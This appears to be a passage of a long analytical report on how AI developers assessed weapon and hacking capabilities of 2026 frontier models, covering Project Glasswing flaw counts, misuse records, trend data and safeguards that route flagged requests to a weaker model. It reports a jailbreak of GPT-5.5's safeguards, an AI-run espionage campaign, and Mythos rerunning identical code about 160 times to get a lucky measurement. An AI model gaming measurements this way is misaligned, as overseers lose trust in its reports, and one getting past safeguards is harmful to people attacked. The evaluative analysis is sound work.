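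The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the product performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models like o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. OpenAI's decision to treat the agent as High might be justified by its new tools or by second thoughts about the earlier models, but a jump in test scores wasn't the reason. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as good practice for the industry.

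Companies that classified their models as a precaution never claimed to have shown that the models can help novices make weapons, so the laboratory trial does not prove them wrong. The trial does suggest that mid-2025 models are less dangerous than their question scores had implied. Whether companies should add protections when they are unsure about the danger depends on who should carry the burden of proof.

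### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's 2026 policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons. Since these have been made before, the main worry is that a model will guide people with only basic training. CB-2 covers help with new weapons and is more about whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not reach CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. According to the digest page *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic had pointed to specific weaknesses in Mythos Preview, which made overly complicated plans, could not reliably tell workable ideas from unworkable ones, and was poor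 at genuinely new approaches.

Anthropic seems to have handled doubt differently at the two thresholds. In 2025, it brought in stronger protections because it could not rule out that a model would help with known weapons. In June 2026, it acknowledged growing doubt about new weapons but still placed the model below the threshold for them. The two decisions may still be consistent, because an uncertain judgement that a model is below a threshold differs from being unable to judge. The practical difference was also limited, since the public version of the model already blocked high-risk biology. But outsiders are left unsure how much doubt would trigger CB-2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists an updated threshold for new weapons, so findings from different months may not refer to exactly the same level.

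Anthropic again found no CB-2 capability in Mythos 5.2, released in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise that gave experts 16 hours with the model to work on one of two research scenarios. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

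Nobody did the work without the model, so the days saved and the participants' answers are both guesses, and weaker evidence than a control group would provide. The feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion more directly. Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Anthropic gave the public version, Fable, strong biology safeguards and let organisations in biomedical research apply for Mythos.

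### Slow trials and new models

Laboratory trials are too slow for most release decisions. According to the METR post, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to building a major biology benchmark. Time and skilled staff were scarcer than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

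The post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. Companies would still use the quick tests for each release and tighten their safeguards if a trial later showed more danger. Tightening safeguards later could work for a model on a company's own servers, but not for an open-weight model.

The people and tasks in a trial also limit its conclusions. Hong and colleagues tested novices working alone, but a trained biologist or a small team might get more from a model and would need less help to be dangerous. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and combine the tasks, and a model might help with that work more or less than with the tasks in the trial.

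Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Anthropic's 2026 trials used current models, but with experts and written work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* reports tests of current models on 100 routine laboratory problems, but the models interpreted experimental data on their own rather than helping a novice.

The clearest recent randomised comparison, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is from outside biology. Participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot and has no direct bearing on weapons. But comparing a new model with an older one, instead of with the internet alone, comes closer to measuring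 marginal risk, because an attacker could already use the older model.

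## What happened when the models were used

Trials with people take months, but evidence from real use arrived within weeks of Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Members of Project Glasswing ran the model on their own software and published some of the results. These reports make it hard to doubt that AI models can find many serious flaws. It is much less clear how much Mythos contributed, or how much harm attackers could have done with it.

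### Flaws found through Project Glasswing

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave one of the most detailed accounts in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 security flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security flaws across all its April releases, compared with a usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

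Besides the 271, the April total included 41 flaws that outside researchers had reported. Mozilla's staff found the other 111. They found about a third of these with Mythos, but the fixes went into releases other than Firefox 150. They found about another third with other models and the rest by older methods such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd input until it crashes.

Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. By May 22, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws.

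The security company Palo Alto Networks scanned over 130 of its products. Klarich (2026), in *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity*, reported that the company's May advisory listed 26 CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of software flaws), compared with fewer than five in a normal month. The 26 entries covered 75 separate flaws. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) compared the number of flaws with a usual month, while Anthropic reported an increase of just over five times by comparing the number of patches. An April post with the same title as Klarich's, from Palo Alto Networks (2026), claimed that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts) in under three weeks. The company sells protection against such attacks, which gives it an interest in large numbers. It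 also used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the results can't all be attributed to Mythos.

Epoch AI looked for the effect in public records by counting the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 notable organisations. The counts were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the numbers to grow further, because organisations often publish a flaw long after finding it.

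### Better models or more searching

The number of flaws that an organisation finds depends on two things:

flaws found = amount of searching × flaws found per unit of searching

The 21 organisations would have matched May's figure if they had searched 3.6 times as much with tools no better than before, provided the flaws had not become harder to find. Spending on searches did rise. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and OpenAI supported more searching through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Epoch AI therefore did not treat the higher figure as proof that Mythos finds more flaws on a fixed budget.

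A clean test would give Mythos and an older model the same code, tools and budget. Cloudflare came closest to this. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes running other frontier models through the same scanning system, where they found "a fair number" of the same bugs but tended to stop before building a working attack. Cloudflare gave no figures for the overlap, but its account suggests that models already on sale could have found many of the bugs discovered that spring.

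Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) compares the 271 flaws from the Mythos test with the 22 that Mozilla fixed after earlier testing with Claude Opus 4.6. This twelvefold difference combines a new model with new tools, and probably with more computing. Between the two tests, Mozilla built a system that sends many copies of a model to search different files in parallel and makes them prove each suspected flaw with a test case. Mozilla credits both the better models and its own better techniques. Monthly fixes had already climbed to between 60 and 70 in February and March, before the April spike.

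Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Schneier's denial still seems too strong, because Mythos gave Cloudflare fewer doubtful findings and clearer instructions for reproducing flaws, so its staff needed less time to decide what to fix. That is an advantage when experts' time is scarce, even if an older model could have found the same flaws.

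The models let a team find more bugs in a month, but none of this required a new kind of hacking. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found.

### The curl case

Sceptics often cite curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Someone with access to Mythos used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code, and on May 6 the project received a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote on his blog (2026) that after several hours of checking, his team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. He wrote that three others were false positives and the last was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI had described all four rejected findings as false positives. Stenberg concluded that the excitement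 about Mythos had been "primarily marketing".

Mythos was at a disadvantage because it scanned curl after other AI tools had. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg acknowledged that they had easier bugs to find. Epoch AI suggested that the earlier tools had found everything Mythos could have found.

But halfway through the release cycle, the curl project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its June release, only one of them from the Mythos report. By November, it had confirmed 81 so far in 2026. Some may have come from code added after the Mythos scan, but that single scan probably missed many flaws that researchers later found with other tools. This is good evidence against the idea that Mythos finds nearly everything, but weaker evidence about how it compares with other models, since nobody gave them the same starting point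 or number of attempts.

Anthropic scanned curl again in the autumn, through a free service for open-source projects. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities on November 5. The team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and the last suggested a fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. The model had therefore found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, but it was poor at judging which problems mattered for security. The two scans can't be compared closely, because curl had raised its standard for a vulnerability in the meantime and Stenberg didn't know which model Anthropic had used.

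### From a flaw to an attack

The 180 high-severity flaws were worth fixing, but they did not give attackers 180 separate ways into a user's computer. Mozilla usually rates a flaw as high severity from its symptoms, such as a certain kind of crash, without checking whether anyone could build an attack on it. Firefox also isolates its parts from one another, so an attacker generally has to combine several flaws to take over a computer. Mozilla's engineers saw in the records of the searches that the models repeatedly tried to escape this isolation by a route that an earlier design change had closed.

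Cloudflare saw the clearest difference between Mythos and other models at this later stage. Mythos could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, then write the code, run it and correct it when it failed. Mythos was also better at building exploits on harder benchmarks. Counts of flaws therefore don't measure the ability in which Mythos stood out most.

Mythos's counts of software flaws shrink when people check them. By late May, it had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They found that 90.6% were real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. Project maintainers were stricter. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers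 had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two grades, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

Garrity, of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, also questioned Anthropic's later claim that 91.4% of its findings were real. He pointed out that Anthropic's public ledger contained more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. However, the 245 withdrawn entries were 9% of the 2,736 in the ledger, close to the 8.6% that Anthropic's figure implies. Maintainers had not yet fixed most of the rest and may reject more of them.

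Repairs have lagged far behind discoveries. As of May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down. By September, Anthropic had 26,153 findings, and its ledger listed 202 as fixed, although its dashboard listed 421. The argument that withholding Mythos gave defenders a head start therefore needs qualifying. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, which have paid staff, used the time well. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers and had fixed few of the reported flaws less than three weeks before Anthropic released the stronger Fable 5 to the public.

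### Recorded misuse

One of the most serious known cases came before Mythos. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations around the world, succeeding in a small number of cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, and estimated that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work. If Anthropic is right on both points, state attackers were getting substantial help from a model on general sale months before any company restricted one for its hacking ability.

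That degree of automation seems to have remained unusual in the first half of 2026. Recorded Future, a company that tracks hacking groups, found that AI-assisted attacks had become more visible but mostly added to existing methods. It placed most malware with AI features in the low to middle levels of its maturity scale, well short of autonomous operation. Its examples include the first known Android malware to use generative AI, and AI-assisted malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations. But it saw a warning in the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents acted with little human help during a test.

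Counts of exploited flaws have risen but show no sign of an explosion. Recorded Future identified 215 in the first half of 2026, up 34% on a year earlier. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 using VulnCheck's list, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly published CVEs grew by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to the figures for 2024 and 2025. But the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

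Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, roughly the same share as for flaws in general. He traced 126 published CVEs to Anthropic's findings, and attackers had exploited one. He concluded that AI vulnerability discovery had been overhyped relative to the evidence.

The figures show that flaws found by defenders with AI are not unusually likely to be exploited. But they are a poor measure of misuse, because a criminal who finds a flaw with a model doesn't register it as an AI discovery, and a list of exploited flaws doesn't record which tools the attackers used. A low exploitation rate would also be expected if Glasswing succeeded and defenders found and repaired flaws first.

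Official warnings can be just as hard to interpret. The Australian Signals Directorate warned in July of a large campaign against website software, but Garrity, who cites the warning, doesn't link the campaign to AI. Developers can most easily tell whether an attack used their model, because they can see what customers ask it to do. Anthropic uncovered the espionage campaign this way. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody else can see the requests.

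In mid-May, Klarich estimated that organisations had three to five months before AI-driven exploits started to become normal, which would be between mid-August and mid-October. Both half-year counts end in June, too early to test his forecast. They also cover only three weeks of Fable 5's public release and none of GPT-6 Astra's.

### The argument from the absence of disaster

Epoch AI reported on June 11 that some sceptics thought Anthropic must have exaggerated the danger of Mythos. They argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking tests, and that no cyber catastrophe had followed when OpenAI released it to the public.

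Epoch AI was writing exactly seven weeks after GPT-5.5's release. If catastrophes happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is:

probability of no event = e^(−rate × weeks)

If catastrophes happened at an average weekly rate of 3 divided by the number of weeks observed, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. Seven weeks without a catastrophe therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.43 a week, or 22 a year. Hardly anyone who supported restricting Mythos had predicted that many.

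An average of one catastrophe a year would be a strong reason to withhold a model. Even at that rate, there is an 87% chance that seven weeks would pass without one. Someone who had thought one catastrophe a year and none at all equally likely should, after seven weeks without a catastrophe, have lowered the probability of one a year only from 50% to 47%.

Harm can also take time to become known. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it in mid-November, about eight weeks later. With the same delay, an attack made on the day of GPT-5.5's release would still have been undisclosed when the sceptics were making their argument. A catastrophe such as a widespread power cut would be obvious at once, but investigators might need months to establish that a model had helped cause it.

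The table shows how much the limit would fall if no catastrophe came to light by December 1.

| Quiet period since GPT-5.5's release | Weeks that count | Highest compatible rate | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| To June 11, no delay | 7 | 0.43 a week | 22 |
| To June 11, eight-week delay | 0 | No limit | No limit |
| To December 1, no delay | 32 | 0.09 a week | 5 |
| To December 1, eight-week delay | 24 | 0.13 a week | 7 |

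Even the longer period is too short to rule out a rate of several catastrophes a year. It is somewhat more informative than that calculation implies, because by then the public could also use the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and, for most functions, Astra.

The public used all of these models with safeguards. On OpenAI's own benchmark, the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced hacking requests, while the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI had trained the restricted model specially for this work, but refusals probably explain most of a gap this large. A determined attacker may still get past the safeguards, as AISI did with GPT-5.5 in six hours. If, for illustration, GPT-5.5's filters stopped nine in ten attempted attacks, seven weeks without a catastrophe would be compatible with up to 4.3 catastrophes a week from the same model without filters. Mythos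 Preview's hacking classifiers blocked nothing, so the lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release was little evidence that Anthropic could safely have sold Mythos as it was.

The argument counts against the most alarming predictions, such as a wave of disasters within days of any public release at this level. It also modestly supports OpenAI's judgement that it could release GPT-5.5 with safeguards.

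### What real use can add to a later decision

Before a first release, a company has no record of how its model behaves in the world. A restricted release creates part of that record. Through Glasswing, Anthropic got figures on real flaws, false alarms and repair times that no benchmark could have provided, but those figures came from defenders working on their own code. Data from vetted users can't show how often criminals would try to misuse a model, or how often they would succeed.

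After a public release, the developer can start to measure this. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is dangerous and too slow. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a year takes three years without an event, and no leading model stays current for that long. Smaller events are frequent enough for the developer to get an answer in weeks. It can count the attacks it blocks, the accounts it bans and the jailbreaks that outsiders report, then trace how far the successful attacks got. Developers hold most of this data, so outsiders would need access to it to check a claim that safeguards are working.

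Such a record is useful for the next model only if that model is not much more capable. A clean record for GPT-5.6 would have been evidence that the filters Astra inherited worked, but it could not have shown what attackers would do with Astra's new ability to complete attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI again had to rely on tests for that part of the decision.

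## Impressions of a leap and measured trends

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and some were convinced it was far stronger than anything they had tried. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report on Anthropic's own testing, begins with "overall impressions". It calls the model a "watershed moment for security" and puts it "in a different league" from Opus 4.6. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison quotes Nicholas Carlini as saying that he had found more bugs in a couple of weeks than in the rest of his life.

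When people call a model a leap, they may mean that it is much better than the last one they used, or that it is above the trend in AI progress for its date. Only the second requires measurement. When progress is fast, even a model exactly on trend can be startling. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) describes feeling "a sense of vertigo" when he looks at a graph showing several years of steady rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score for general ability.

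People outside Anthropic were impressed too. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called 271 vulnerabilities "an extraordinary number" and quoted Mozilla, which had written of "vertigo". AISI called Mythos "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly. But some experts had noticed a sudden change before Anthropic announced Mythos. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said that AI-written bug reports had gone from laughably bad to good and that "the world switched" about a month earlier. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic had access to Mythos then, so other models probably produced most of those reports.

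### Ratings and surveys

Anthropic's system card gives numbers for some of its impressions. More than a dozen specialists rated Mythos's help with biological and chemical weapons, and their median rating was 2 out of 4. Anthropic read this as a meaningful sign of ability with known weapons (CB-1). For ability with new ones (CB-2), it would have required a third of the experts, and at least three, to give a 4. Only two biology experts gave even a 3, so Mythos reached the first mark but fell far short of the second.

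Several of the specialists found that the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this might partly be because people don't recognise errors outside their own field. The same warning applies to much of the praise for new models.

Anthropic relied on impressions even more when it assessed Mythos's ability to do AI research. Mythos had saturated the automated tests the company used to rule out a dangerous ability to speed up AI development. Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said yes, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it would qualify after three months of work on its tools. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the share of all staff who would say yes could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 27%.

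Anthropic said it placed Mythos below the threshold mainly because of a judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy. After talking to staff and watching them work, the officer concluded that Mythos was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admitted of this judgement that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", and published examples of Mythos's failures to convey the reasoning. In one, Mythos ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimisation task, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. In this case, experienced users' impressions gave less cause for alarm than the test scores did.

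In a separate survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that Anthropic published neither the survey question nor a definition of productivity. Someone might do this week's tasks four times faster with AI, but some of those tasks may be low-value work that they would have skipped without it. The post's low-confidence guess is that Mythos helps about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times faster.

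The missing definition matters because Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The post assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. With no extra computing for experiments, this gives:

pace of progress = ⅔ × (speed of staff)^0.55 + ⅓

If staff worked four times faster, the pace would rise to about 1.75 times its old level, and doubling it would require them to work about 5.3 times faster. But Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would require roughly ten times the benefit its staff had reported. The same survey answer is therefore close to the threshold by the first estimate and far below it by Anthropic's.

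### The general trend and the hacking trend

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the ECI has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering). Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, used the index to argue for calm in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, writing that Mythos was "not actually far off trend". He relied on a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had not yet released an official score for Mythos, so outsiders had to estimate one.

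On hacking tasks, by contrast, AISI found that Mythos and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" both of its earlier trends. In November 2025, it had estimated that models' 80% time horizon on these tasks was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold in a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. AISI could not tell whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

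The earlier trend seems fairly solid, since leaving out any single model keeps the 4.7-month figure between 4.1 and 5.0. It is much less certain how far the two new models exceeded the trend, because AISI had few human timings for its six longest tasks and the models solved nearly all of those tasks. GPT-5.5 was also above the trend, and OpenAI sold it to the public, so exceeding the trend can't by itself explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos.

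Marcus and AISI could both be right, because the ECI combines about forty benchmarks from many fields. Suppose hacking made up a tenth of the index and Mythos was exactly on trend in everything else. Epoch AI's central estimate, from its separate hacking index, is that Mythos is seven months ahead in hacking. That lead would put Mythos 0.7 months ahead on the general index, or about 0.8 points at 14 points a year. A difference that small would be hard to notice, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, is 2.8 points wide.

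Evidence from related fields supports this explanation. On METR's tests of software work, AISI estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.2 months without Mythos and 4.0 with it, so adding Mythos hardly changed the trend. Epoch AI found that the faster progress since 2024 was mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Hacking results are easy to check because an exploit either works or fails.

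Anthropic's own version of the ECI fits less neatly. The company drew one straight line through the scores of its earlier leading models and another through the recent ones. The ratio of the slopes would mean that Anthropic's models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the second line began. With the latest starting point, however, the second line ran through only two models, so Mythos' score largely determined the slope, and few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure that score well. Anthropic was also comparing Mythos with its own earlier models, and a company can break its own trend by catching up with its rivals.

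*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* treated the jump as real and converted it into METR's measure. It predicted that Mythos would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 87 hours, up from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's tests could not check this prediction because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Two months later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5's ability in AI research was "on the expected trendline" and that its hacking scores were only modestly above those of Mythos Preview. This is weak evidence for a single jump, because even AISI's pace implies an increase of only about a third in two months.

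### How a small gain can look sudden

A model that improves at an ordinary rate can still cross quickly from failure to success on a long task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as AISI's range "The Last Ones" does, and that a model has the same chance p of completing each one. If a single failure ends the attack, then:

chance of completing the attack = p³²

| Success on each step | Whole attack completed | Average steps completed |
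|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 98%, a seemingly modest improvement, makes a completed attack about fifteen times as likely. GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 runs and the later version of Mythos in 6 of 10. Under this formula, those results correspond to success rates of 96.3% and 98.4% per step, a gap of about two percentage points.

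Real steps are not equally hard, and a model can often retry one. The first version of Mythos completed 3 of 10 runs, for which the formula predicts an average of about 18 steps. The model averaged 22, which suggests that the harder steps come late in the attack. The exact percentages in the table therefore shouldn't be applied to real models, but a long chain of steps will still magnify small gains.

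One difficult step can have the same effect. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment as a benchmark. According to the system card, almost all the successful runs used the same two bugs. Anthropic suspected, from a few records of its attempts, that the weaker Sonnet 4.6 had identified the same two bugs but could not take the next step. A model that learns to take that step can go from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding, which can look like a new kind of ability. Mythos was still ahead when Anthropic removed the two bugs, so its improvement was not limited to exploiting that pair. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences.

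Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos for its hacking abilities, which they say came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Attacks involve a chain of steps, which may explain how this general progress led to a jump in hacking. If an attack needs all three skills, ordinary gains in each can combine into a large gain in completed attacks.

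Reliability changes how people use a model as well as how often it succeeds. Early testers told Anthropic that Mythos was the first model they could "set and forget" on tasks lasting many hours. Some users who worked with it interactively found it too slow and saw less benefit. Only the first group could notice that it no longer needed constant supervision.

Marcus thinks METR's best-known graph makes it hard to see how unreliable models still are, because it counts a model as able to do a task if the model succeeds half the time. He is right that half is a low bar for a company that wants to hand over work without checking it. The objection is weaker for hacking, because AISI requires 80% success and an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD in a search of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total.

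Easy tests can also make progress look sudden, because saturated benchmarks hide gains until someone tries the model on real software. And users are more excited about new abilities at first than they are later. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that Mythos had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company investigated, it found that each contribution was real but "smaller or differently shaped" than people had thought. In some cases Mythos had carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only positive claims, which could bias the finding, since it did not look for contributions that staff had underrated.

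Demonstrations add to the impression of a leap because companies choose which ones to publish. When Anthropic announced Mythos, developers had not yet patched more than 99% of the flaws the model had found, so outsiders saw only a few chosen examples. As evidence that the rest were similar, Carlini and colleagues reported that security contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. In the larger check reported in late May, reviewers confirmed only 62.4% of the serious findings as high or critical. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the early sample gave too favourable a picture.

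Withholding a model also makes it seem more dangerous. Most people could not try Mythos, so they had to judge its strength from Anthropic's refusal to sell it. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes the debate that followed over whether Mythos began an era of AI-aided hacking or was a fairly normal improvement. Willison saw that the refusal was good publicity but expected the caution to be justified. He checked one claim by looking up OpenBSD's fix in its public code history, where the surrounding lines were indeed about 27 years old. This was good evidence that the flaw was real, but it didn't show whether an older model would have missed it.

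### GPT-2 and GPT-5

GPT-2 shows how a judgement of danger can turn out too cautious. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full model, largely because its staff feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. There was no established test or threshold for that danger. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also reported that outside researchers had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

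Mowshowitz considers the worry reasonable for its time. The lack of misuse is a reason to doubt a warning that rests on little more than how impressive a model seems. It doesn't show that the delay was pointless, since OpenAI used the time to study the smaller versions in public.

Impressions of GPT-5, in August 2025, erred in the other direction. The model set a record on the ECI, with a score of about 150, yet many users found it disappointing. This was partly because OpenAI had removed older models that people liked, and because a first-day fault in the system that chose between GPT-5's faster and slower versions made it seem less capable than it was.

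Frequent releases had also made the step to GPT-5 small. OpenAI's o3, released that April, already scored 147, so people moving from it to GPT-5 gained about three points. Someone moving from o1-mini, released eleven months before GPT-5, would have gained about 13. Whether a new model feels like a leap depends on how old the person's previous model is and what they had been led to expect. If OpenAI had decided how to release GPT-5 by how excited its users were, it would have underrated the most capable model on the index.

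### What expert judgement can add

Experts can notice an ability before anyone has built a test for it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic's main concern in its internal testing was Mythos' ability to build the parts of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack. The company acted on this concern in April. Independent benchmarks hard enough to show Mythos' lead in building exploits came out in the following weeks and supported the company's judgement on that point. If Anthropic had waited for these benchmarks, the model might already have been on sale.

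The same experts had an interest in the answer. Anthropic's staff gain if people think their model is powerful, and its partners got early access that their competitors lacked. Outside experts are more independent but may know the model only from what the company publishes. Independence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Experts and forecasters who predicted the results of the laboratory trial overestimated the success rate of novices with AI models about fivefold.

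That error came to light because someone had written the forecasts down before the results. Developers could do the same with impressions of a new model. Each person would record which version they had used, for how long, what they had compared it with and what stake they had in the answer. They would also describe something that the model should be able to do if they were right, and put a probability on it. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is then:

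score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. An expert who gives an 80% chance that a model will complete a new cyber range scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. An expert who answers 50% scores 0.25 either way. After a few dozen forecasts, a developer could see which of its experts predict better than extending the trend line does, and give those experts' warnings more weight.

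Some expert opinions are specific enough to test. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) expects Mythos to be weakest on software unlike its training material, such as industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software. He adds that an attacker who knows one of these fields could make up for the weakness. A tester could check both predictions by testing the model on flaws of similar difficulty in familiar and unfamiliar software, with and without a specialist's help.

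Blind comparisons would reduce the effect of novelty and reputation. Experts would work with the new model and an older one without knowing which was which, then say which was stronger and at what. Blinding is harder when a model has a recognisable style, but these comparisons cost far less than a laboratory trial. Developers can also improve surveys by publishing the questions and limitations, as Anthropic did for another staff survey of 132 engineers and researchers.

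The Redwood post suggested that an outside organisation should survey or interview staff at AI companies, using the same definitions everywhere. METR, an outside organisation, has since assessed Anthropic. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of AI progress there had about doubled. METR added that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. An outside assessor has less to gain from a dramatic answer than the company does, but readers still have to trust its conclusion when the evidence is confidential.

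## Tests of safeguards and of unauthorised behaviour

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable was released to the public, while access to Mythos was restricted. Because the two are equally capable, no capability test could explain this difference. The public release depended on whether Fable's safeguards worked, which requires a different kind of test.

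### How Fable 5 passed requests to a weaker model

Anthropic put classifiers in front of Fable to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. According to Axios, Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic thought most users would prefer a weaker answer to a refusal.

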